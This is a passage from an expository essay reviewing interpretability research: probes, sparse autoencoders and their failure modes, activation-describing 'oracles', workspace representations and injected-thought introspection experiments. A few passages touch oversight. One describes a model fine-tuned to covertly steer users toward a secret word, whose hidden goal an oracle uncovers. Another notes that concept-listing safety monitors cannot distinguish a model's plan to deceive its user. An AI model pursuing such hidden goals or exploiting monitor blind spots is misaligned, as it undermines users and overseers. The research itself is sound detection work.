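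Suppose the directions are (2, 0) for concept 1, (−0.5, 0.87) for concept 2 and (−0.5, −0.87) for concept 3, which puts them 120 degrees apart. A probe with the vector (0.5, 0.29) gives 1 for concept 1 at full strength, 0 for concept 2 and −0.5 for concept 3. This probe makes no mistakes on the training data. When concepts 1 and 2 are active, its output equals the strength of concept 1. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, its output is never above zero, so it correctly classifies concept 1 as below 0.5.

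When concepts 1 and 3 occur together, the probe's output is the strength of concept 1 minus half the strength of concept 3. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.8, the output is 0.3, which gives the wrong answer. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe's accuracy on the new pair is 75%, and it errs only by failing to detect concept 1 when it is strong. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the probe already classifies that data perfectly. A probe perpendicular to concept 3 would fix this pair, but concept 2 would then interfere. In two dimensions, no probe can be unaffected by both and still respond to concept 1.

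The activation still contains enough information to identify the active concepts and their strengths. For strengths of 0.7 and 0.8, the activation is (1, −0.69), which lies between the directions of concepts 1 and 3, so those must be the two active concepts. Solving two equations then gives their strengths. But working out which pair is active is a non-linear step, so a network can encode concepts linearly even though a linear probe can't recover them reliably.

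### Sparse coding and compressed sensing

*Sparse coding* generalises this procedure. Given an activation y and a dictionary W, whose columns are the concepts' directions, it looks for the strengths h that minimise

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the strengths reconstruct the activation. The second is the sum of their absolute values, which favours explanations with few active concepts. In the example, strengths of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0 produce the same activation as 0.7, 0 and 0.8. If strengths can't be negative, sparse coding selects the second set because its total is 1.5 rather than 2.0.

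For each activation, Barin-Pacela and colleagues run an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with every strength at zero. Each step adjusts the strengths to improve the reconstruction, then shrinks them all and sets the smallest to zero. An SAE's encoder instead calculates all the strengths in one pass, using weights it learned from the training data. This is much faster, but the encoder can come to depend on which concepts usually occur together.

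The theory of *compressed sensing* describes when a sparse solution can be recovered. If at most k of m concepts are active and their directions are suitably random, non-linear recovery needs on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear recovery needs at least on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(m/k). For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

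These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only rough. In the researchers' simulations with 50 to 200 concepts, recovery became reliable at about twice the number of dimensions that the formula gives. Doubling 920 gives 1,840, which is still well below 4,096. The number of active concepts matters more, and nobody knows that number for a real model. With 20 active concepts instead of 100, the same formula gives only about 1,400 dimensions for linear recovery.

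### Recovery when the true concepts are known

To test the methods, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from 50 to 10,000 concepts with known directions. Concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. They trained the same kind of classifier on each method's output to judge whether concept 1's value was above 0.5.

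With the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 0.97 accuracy on the held-out combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. The average correlation between recovered and true strengths was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, but the paper's conclusion gives a minimum of 0.83 for new ones. The paper calls the recovery "near-perfect", which fits the accuracy better than the correlation. Nobody has the true dictionary of a real model, but the result shows that superposition itself doesn't make new combinations unreadable.

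The next method had to learn its dictionary by alternating between estimating the strengths and improving the directions. With up to 500 concepts, its accuracy on new combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more concepts it did worse than the probe, and at 10,000 the correlation between its estimates and the true strengths was only about 0.3. It did about as badly on familiar combinations as on new ones, which suggests that it had failed to learn the directions in the first place.

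The SAEs' codes were no better than the raw activations as input to the classifier. More data didn't help the SAEs much either. With 100 concepts, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised the learned dictionary's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, but two types of SAE levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a third type got worse.

The researchers also tested an SAE with a larger encoder in the three-concept case. It recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly but encoded every activation from the new pair as one of the familiar pairs. An excellent fit on familiar combinations is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found separate parts.

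### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions, or because its encoder selects the wrong entries from a good dictionary. To distinguish these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If the directions were right, this should have worked about as well as FISTA with the true dictionary.

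A better encoder made little difference for most SAEs. Their correlations stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, while the dictionary learned by the alternating method reached 0.75 to 0.95. A better encoder can't correct wrong directions in the dictionary. If a dictionary has an entry for concepts 1 and 2 together but none for concept 1 alone, no encoder can represent concepts 1 and 3 as two separate active entries.

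The exception was the Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of its strongest entries active. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, where 1 means an identical direction. FISTA, using these directions as its dictionary, achieved a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the entries the SAE's own encoder selected were correct, so much of the error in this case came from the encoder.

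With 5,000 concepts, no method learned the right directions, and the encoders also did badly. When 10 concepts were active, an SAE with the common ReLU activation function turned on about 120 entries, and fewer than 1% of them were correct. The evidence therefore strongly supports the researchers' conclusion that the dictionary is the main problem when there are many concepts, but it gives weaker support for that conclusion about every SAE at every size.

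### Small margins on real models

The true directions in real language models are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on eight sets of texts, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |
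| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |

On Gemma, sparse coding did better than the SAE on all eight sets and than the probe on six. But its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points on both models, or fewer than two texts in a thousand. These results show that sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, which was not obvious in advance.

The results don't show that the method finds parts that recombine. The researchers acknowledge that the texts contained no held-out combinations of concepts, and that no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural language. A simple benchmark of this kind could use reviews labelled by both product and sentiment. Researchers would leave out negative book reviews when fitting each method, then test whether it still detects negative sentiment in them.

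### Does a yellow shovel keep its shovel features?

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) provides more direct evidence about combinations in real models. If an SAE's entries stand for independent concepts, the entries active for "yellow shovel" should include those for "shovel" and those for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues first confirmed that SAEs can behave this way on artificial activations built from known directions. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the entries active for a pair of concepts largely matched the union of those active for each concept alone, with overlap scores mostly between 0.8 and 1.0.

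They then tested SAEs for several families of language models on 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. They compared the entries active at the noun in "This is a shovel" with those active at the same noun in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the original entries were no longer active, and adding more adjectives increased the loss.

This is strong evidence against treating the active entries as a list of independent properties, but it doesn't establish that the SAEs failed. The model's activation at "shovel" also depends on the preceding words, so some of the lost entries may have represented something that really changed, such as that the noun comes straight after "a". It would help to compare these losses with those from adding a word that describes nothing, as in "This is a, well, shovel". The test also measured only whether the noun's entries survived, not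 whether the right entries for "yellow" appeared.

Bolik and colleagues looked for other explanations. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost entries had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. They argue that interference between non-perpendicular directions is unlikely to cause losses this large. A more specific entry, such as one for yellow tools, could also replace a general one, but the losses were similar in SAEs designed to prevent this. For Top-K SAEs, the expectation was unrealistic because a new entry can become active only if another becomes inactive.

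### Splitting and absorption

In larger dictionaries, broad entries often split into narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation entry that splits into entries for commas, full stops and question marks. The larger dictionary may then have no entry for punctuation in general, even if that is the category the model uses.

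In *feature absorption*, the general entry remains but misses some of the cases it should cover. For example, an entry for numbers might stop responding to dates once dates have their own entry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that an SAE's training objective rewards absorption whenever one concept implies another.

Suppose *animal* and *dog* have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one entry for each needs a total strength of 2 to reconstruct the activation. If the dog entry points halfway between the two directions instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second is sparser, so training favours it. The animal entry then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs.

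The animal direction is fully present in the model's activation, but a researcher who trusted this dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals. The SAE causes this apparent misrepresentation. Absorption therefore makes it risky to infer from an inactive SAE entry that the model fails to represent something.

The sparsity penalty also favors composite entries. If redness and triangularity often occur together, one entry for "red triangle" incurs a lower penalty than two separate entries. Training an SAE therefore does little to separate concepts that rarely occur apart in its data.

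### Different runs, different dictionaries

If SAE entries were a model's own parts, we would expect two SAEs trained on the same activations to find the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

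An unstable entry may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that such entries tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces each time, even though the individual directions differ. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the activations are spread evenly over the plane, neither pair is better. The vehicle is then probably the whole plane, and looking for a separate content for each direction would be a mistake.

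The training procedure can also make dictionary entries stable. Martin-Linares and Ling trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in seven rounds. After each round they kept the entries that contributed most to the model's next-token predictions, ending with a core of 197 entries from a dictionary of about 65,000. But each round started with the previous core's encoder weights frozen in place, so the core's survival is weaker evidence than finding the same entries in seven independent runs would be.

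### Dictionaries for random networks

Even perfect agreement between SAEs could reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the model learned. Random networks are a useful control for this, as they were for flexible alignment maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs for trained models, and automatic methods for explaining what entries respond to gave both sets of entries similar scores.

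A network with random weights still gives the word "cat" a different vector from "dog", so an SAE can find an entry that responds to "cat" and is easy to label. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the interpretable entries for random networks tend to be simple like this, often responding to single tokens. An entry that responds to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge would be much harder to explain this way. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract an SAE's features are and comparing them with a random baseline.

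*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar control to the SAE itself. Its baselines fix some components, such as the encoder or decoder directions, at random values and train only the rest. One baseline explained as much of the variation in a language model's activations as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and only 6% less than a fully trained SAE of its own design. Random directions carry no information about how a model works, so a good reconstruction score isn't enough to show that a dictionary contains the model's parts.

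### One true decomposition?

These problems could mean that SAEs are poor at finding a model's true parts, or that no single correct list of parts exists. The best case for a single list is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, and that different sparse combinations of features produce different activations. It also assumes that every combination of K features can occur at enough different strengths.

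Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact dictionary can match this one in both size and sparsity. No exact dictionary can always use fewer than K features, and any dictionary smaller than this one must sometimes use at least 2K. They explain this with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for "pavement-tree" would be efficient until the person had to describe a tree on its own, which would require a second word to cancel the pavement. Separate words for *tree* and *pavement* are better because the two also occur apart.

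Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones. This "recovery principle" predicts that many features found by a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones. They tested it on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

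The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and the narrower features, and the researchers found cases of this. Splitting is weaker evidence against true parts than it had seemed, because the broad feature may be missing only from medium-sized dictionaries.

These findings are compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported, because the models and comparisons were different. A small SAE contains mostly common features, whereas one with 131,000 entries also has to learn many rare ones. But the theorem assumes that exact sums of sparse features exist, and the experiments only partly support that assumption. Even if the activations had a unique description, later layers might not use the features in it.

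Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts the underlying assumption that networks represent all or nearly all features as directions, though he accepts that they represent many this way. Some knowledge may be *tacit*, present only in how the whole system behaves. For example, a chess program may prefer one move because it searched thousands of positions, without any internal state that represents the reason. An explicit state, such as a counter that records how often a procedure has run, may also have no content that we could identify from inputs.

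Smith added in a reply to readers that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that good enough SAEs will converge on the same features. He knew of no evidence that they do, but the results of Peng and colleagues now provide some evidence. Those results don't address tacit knowledge, because a dictionary can only describe what is in the activations.

Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these are an animal's true parts. We can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening of ion channels, depending on what we want to know. On this pluralist view, a dictionary with one entry for dogs and another with an entry for each breed may both be right, and researchers should judge them by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention.

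Even under pluralism, some dictionaries are better than others. Smith describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with enough entries might learn one for each of the nine combinations instead of one for each of the six parts. If its training data contained no green squares, it would learn only eight combinations. Adding "green circle" to "red square" and subtracting "red circle" would give the vector for a green square, but SAEs normally don't allow negative strengths. A dictionary of the six parts could represent the green square by adding "green" and "square".

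Pluralists therefore have a reason to prefer the six parts, which predict more about held-out combinations. Testing on them doesn't settle whether to use *dog* or *greyhound*, because both may recombine well with other concepts. Researchers can accept several levels of detail and still reject a dictionary whose entries work only in combinations already seen.

### Why a list of features is not a statement

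Recombination in this sense concerns only which concepts are present together, so even a perfect dictionary doesn't solve the binding problem. A list of active features can express who did what to whom only if some features stand for pairings, such as dog-as-chaser, or if something outside the list records which features belong together.

Composite entries are therefore not always a defect. "A red triangle and a blue circle" contains the same colours and shapes as "a blue triangle and a red circle", so separate entries for *red* and *triangle* don't distinguish the two phrases, but an entry for "red triangle" does. Such an entry might exist only because it made the SAE's code sparser, or it might reflect how the model binds a colour to a shape. To find out, researchers could transplant the part of the activation that the entry describes into the model's activations as it processes a text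 about a blue triangle and a red circle, then ask the model what colour the triangle is.

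## How should methods that read whole statements from activations be tested?

Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers aim for *thought logging*. A thought logger would take a full description of a system's computation, with any relevant facts about its environment, and list the system's beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. Each entry combines a proposition with an attitude, which a list of active features doesn't do.

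A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, the most significant ones, or those that match a search. A better log would also link each entry to the earlier entries that led to it.

### Causal tracing

Researchers use *causal tracing* to look for the place where a model stores a fact. In the best-known example, which Chalmers takes from Meng and colleagues (2022), the language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer outputs "Paris". They then restore the original activations in different places to see where doing so brings the answer back. Apart from the last layer, just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer matter most. After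 researchers retrain that layer to produce "Rome", the model also outputs advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

Chalmers counts this as a way of reading propositions, but a fragile one. The edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and it seems to handle "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Anyone who believed that the tower was in Rome could use the belief in both directions, so the edit may have changed only a one-way association between words. The method also requires many simulations for each fact, and it can't discover unexpected beliefs because researchers have to choose the facts in advance. So far it covers only beliefs, though Chalmers thinks researchers might extend it to outputs such as "My goal is that …".

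A model's written reasoning consists of sentences, some about goals, but Chalmers notes that it often misdescribes the internal process and leaves much of it out. Propositional probes read the activations instead, but only for names and relations that researchers have listed beforehand.

### Language models that describe activations

Some newer methods use one language model to describe the activations of another, the *target*. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these methods. Patchscopes inserts one of the target's activations into the describing model while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and takes the continuation as the description. LatentQA trains the describing model to answer questions about the activations it receives.

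*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends LatentQA with more varied training. In its main example, researchers had fine-tuned the target model to play a game of leading the user to a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The describing model, or oracle, received the target's activations and correctly named the goal and the word.

An oracle's fluent answer could come from the target's state, the text the target read, or the oracle's own knowledge. If an activation reveals only that the text mentions Alice, and the oracle already knows where Alice comes from, the oracle's answer about where she comes from is not evidence that the target knows. Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

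They tested this on questions from earlier work, such as which currency the United States uses. For comparison, they gave the text and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the describing model. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Model | LatentQA training | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

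Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a method reads anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the target's text from its activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. The Llama model's average accuracy was also 0.64. Given their scores, the trained describing models could work by reconstructing the text, though this result doesn't prove that they do. When the target and the describing model had different knowledge, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew.

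The secret word is a better test, because the target learned it through fine-tuning and it wasn't in the prompt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle named such words correctly 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

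Bauer and colleagues also designed training questions that are harder to guess. A separate language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The text of the first part shouldn't reveal the answer, but the target's activations on that text plausibly might. On a benchmark where guessing scores 0, training on these questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes to the training raised it to 0.435.

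The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 on questions about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, which was slightly better than a text-only model of the same kind. This is modest evidence of privileged information, but a stronger text-only model might have done as well. Bauer and colleagues say oracles still often invent details. They are more hopeful about *natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 method that learns to explain activations in sentences without labelled answers.

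### A workspace of words

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models contain representations with a similar function. These representations hold *verbalizable* information, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes as information that a model doesn't output but could if asked.

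Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token c in the vocabulary:

v_c = Jᵀu_c.

J contains the average effect, over many prompts, of each coordinate in a middle layer on each coordinate in the final layer. The vector u_c turns the final layer into a score for the word c. If raising the first coordinate of the middle layer by 1 raises the score of "cat" by 3 on average, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 1, the direction for "cat" is (3, 1). The method then approximates an activation as a sum of at most 25 such directions with non-negative weights, and the words for those directions are the contents of the workspace.

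Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses these contents by swapping concepts in the middle of its reasoning. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), they chose questions whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, replaced that concept in the workspace, and checked whether the answer changed to match the replacement. The 2026 paper repeated the original study's experiments on three models, and the experiments that succeeded differed from model to model.

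*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied a related lens to models that process both images and text. It asked them 40 questions about the capital of a country that was identified only by its flag. Changing the country in the activations could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control. These results support the claim that later layers use the concepts, but the interventions changed concepts rather than whole statements.

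### Using a message or passing on an answer

He and Wu designed a stricter test of whether the receiver of a message computes with it. They transplanted activations that the network itself had produced for another text. The test distinguishes three possibilities, illustrated earlier by the person with the ball: the receiver ignores the message, passes on a finished answer, or combines the message with its own memory. Before looking at any outputs, He and Wu chose cases where these possibilities predict different answers. They knew exactly which answer each one predicted because they had made up the facts.

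They first tried the method on four small networks whose design determined where the computation happened, and it was right in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to models that had learned how to use a workspace. In two of these, the modules hardly used it. Transplants changed none of their 2,048 answers, and 2,017 remained correct with the workspace's messages set to zero. Two others used the workspace but could manage without it, because they had a second route between modules. They lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was switched off, a result that would have been misleading on its own. Transplants moved 76 and 134 outputs to the answer that combines the message with memory, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size.

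In one experiment, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generated a name and later looked it up in a table. Transplanting that name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

He and Wu did not test the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found, but they call such representations "the natural next target". In an ordinary language model, it is harder to identify which later components read the workspace, and other routes may carry the same information.

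### Does the workspace represent who did what?

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of workspace in *A Bag of Concepts?*, though for a different property. They point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a safety monitor that lists concepts can't tell the two apart.

The researchers used sentences that paired people such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person appeared in both roles and both positions, in active, passive and other constructions, so word order alone didn't show who acted. They then tested whether linear probes could recover the roles from activations at the end of the sentence. Guessing would score 0.5.

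| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything except the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the workspace's size | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

These probes can recover almost no role information from the workspace. But the high scores for the full activation come from probes tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. On pairs left out of training, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up, but it still means that the probes had not found a general code for roles at that position. At the person's own token, accuracy on new pairs was slightly better than chance, at 0.594 to 0.644.

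Pushing activations along a fitted role direction changed which person two of the three models named, but it affected the contrast between roles no more than pushing along a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. To check that their edits were strong enough, the researchers also tried to swap one person for another in the workspace. This failed on all three models, so the edits may have been too weak to affect how the models assign roles.

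Removing the workspace at the person's token reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while its accuracy on another question about the same people stayed at 0.920. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Something in that model's workspace therefore affects its accuracy on roles, even though the probes couldn't read it. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles.

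### Detecting a change without identifying it

A model can also report on its own state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Sometimes they detected the injection and named the concept correctly.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) distinguish these two abilities. A *content-sensitive* mechanism would detect which concept is present, while a *content-agnostic* one would detect only that something is unusual. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models.

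| Model | Detected an injection, best layer | Named the concept, best layer | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one. If the models had partial access to the injected content, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble the injected concept, but the most common wrong guess was "apple" whatever the concept was.

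When Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections in later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. A model may therefore name a concept correctly because steering makes it more likely to talk about that concept, rather than because it recognises the concept.

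Some of the detection may also come from a tendency to say yes. With one injection setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Its detection rate with the same setting was higher, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

If an oracle, a model that describes activations, changes its report whenever researchers swap two roles, it has detected a difference. The report must change to the correct statement to show that the oracle reads the content.

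### A test with five versions of one statement

Suppose researchers fine-tune five copies of a model, each on a different version of an invented malpractice case. In the first version, the doctor helped the lawyer. All five copies then read the same prompt, "Recall the malpractice case", and a describing model reports what each copy's activations represent. A describing model that relies only on the prompt must give the same answer for all five copies, probably that the lawyer helped the doctor.

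| Version | Correct report | List of concepts | Prompt-guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Belief: the doctor helped the lawyer | doctor, help, lawyer | Belief: the lawyer helped the doctor |
| Roles swapped | Belief: the lawyer helped the doctor | doctor, help, lawyer | Belief: the lawyer helped the doctor |
| Negated | Belief: the doctor did not help the lawyer | doctor, help, lawyer, not | Belief: the lawyer helped the doctor |
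| One part replaced | Belief: the doctor helped the teacher | doctor, help, teacher | Belief: the lawyer helped the doctor |
| Belief changed to goal | Goal: the doctor helps the lawyer | doctor, help, lawyer | Belief: the lawyer helped the doctor |

The prompt-guesser is right about the swapped version by luck, so researchers should count a success only when a method is right about both the original and the swapped version. A method that always gives the same answer then never succeeds, and one that picks at random between "the doctor helped the lawyer" and the reverse succeeds a quarter of the time.

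The list of concepts detects the replaced part but misses the swap and the change of attitude. It seems to detect the negation, but only because there is one clause. With two clauses, as in the earlier example of humans and robots, it wouldn't show which one "not" applies to.

Changing the attitude requires independent evidence of what each copy believes and wants. Researchers could reward the goal copy whenever the doctor helps the lawyer in a simulated office. They could then show both copies convincing evidence that the doctor hasn't helped. The belief copy should give up its belief, while the goal copy should keep its goal and try to get the doctor to help. A correct report would reflect this difference. The goal copy will probably also have beliefs about whether the doctor has helped, so a correct log may need more than one entry.

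The test is fair only if the copies have learned what the researchers intended. Each copy should correctly answer questions about who received help and about simple consequences, such as who owes whom thanks. Otherwise a wrong report might result from a failure in the copy rather than in the method. The describing model's training should also leave out some combinations. For example, the training data could include lawyers who receive help and teachers who give it, but no lawyers who give help. A correct report on the swapped version would then be evidence that the method can combine familiar parts in a new way.

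None of this shows that the target model uses the reported content. To test that, researchers could give the target two texts, "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the nurse helped the teacher", and transplant only the part of the activations that represents who received help from the second run into the first. If the target then answers as though the doctor helped the teacher, the describing model should report that, although neither text states it. A report guessed from the first text would still name the lawyer, and a report of the transplant's source would name the nurse.

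The edit may need to cover several tokens, because models can spread role information across later words. A describing model could also pass the test by reconstructing a sentence from the edited activations. Researchers would therefore still need the fine-tuned copies, whose prompt contains no such sentence.
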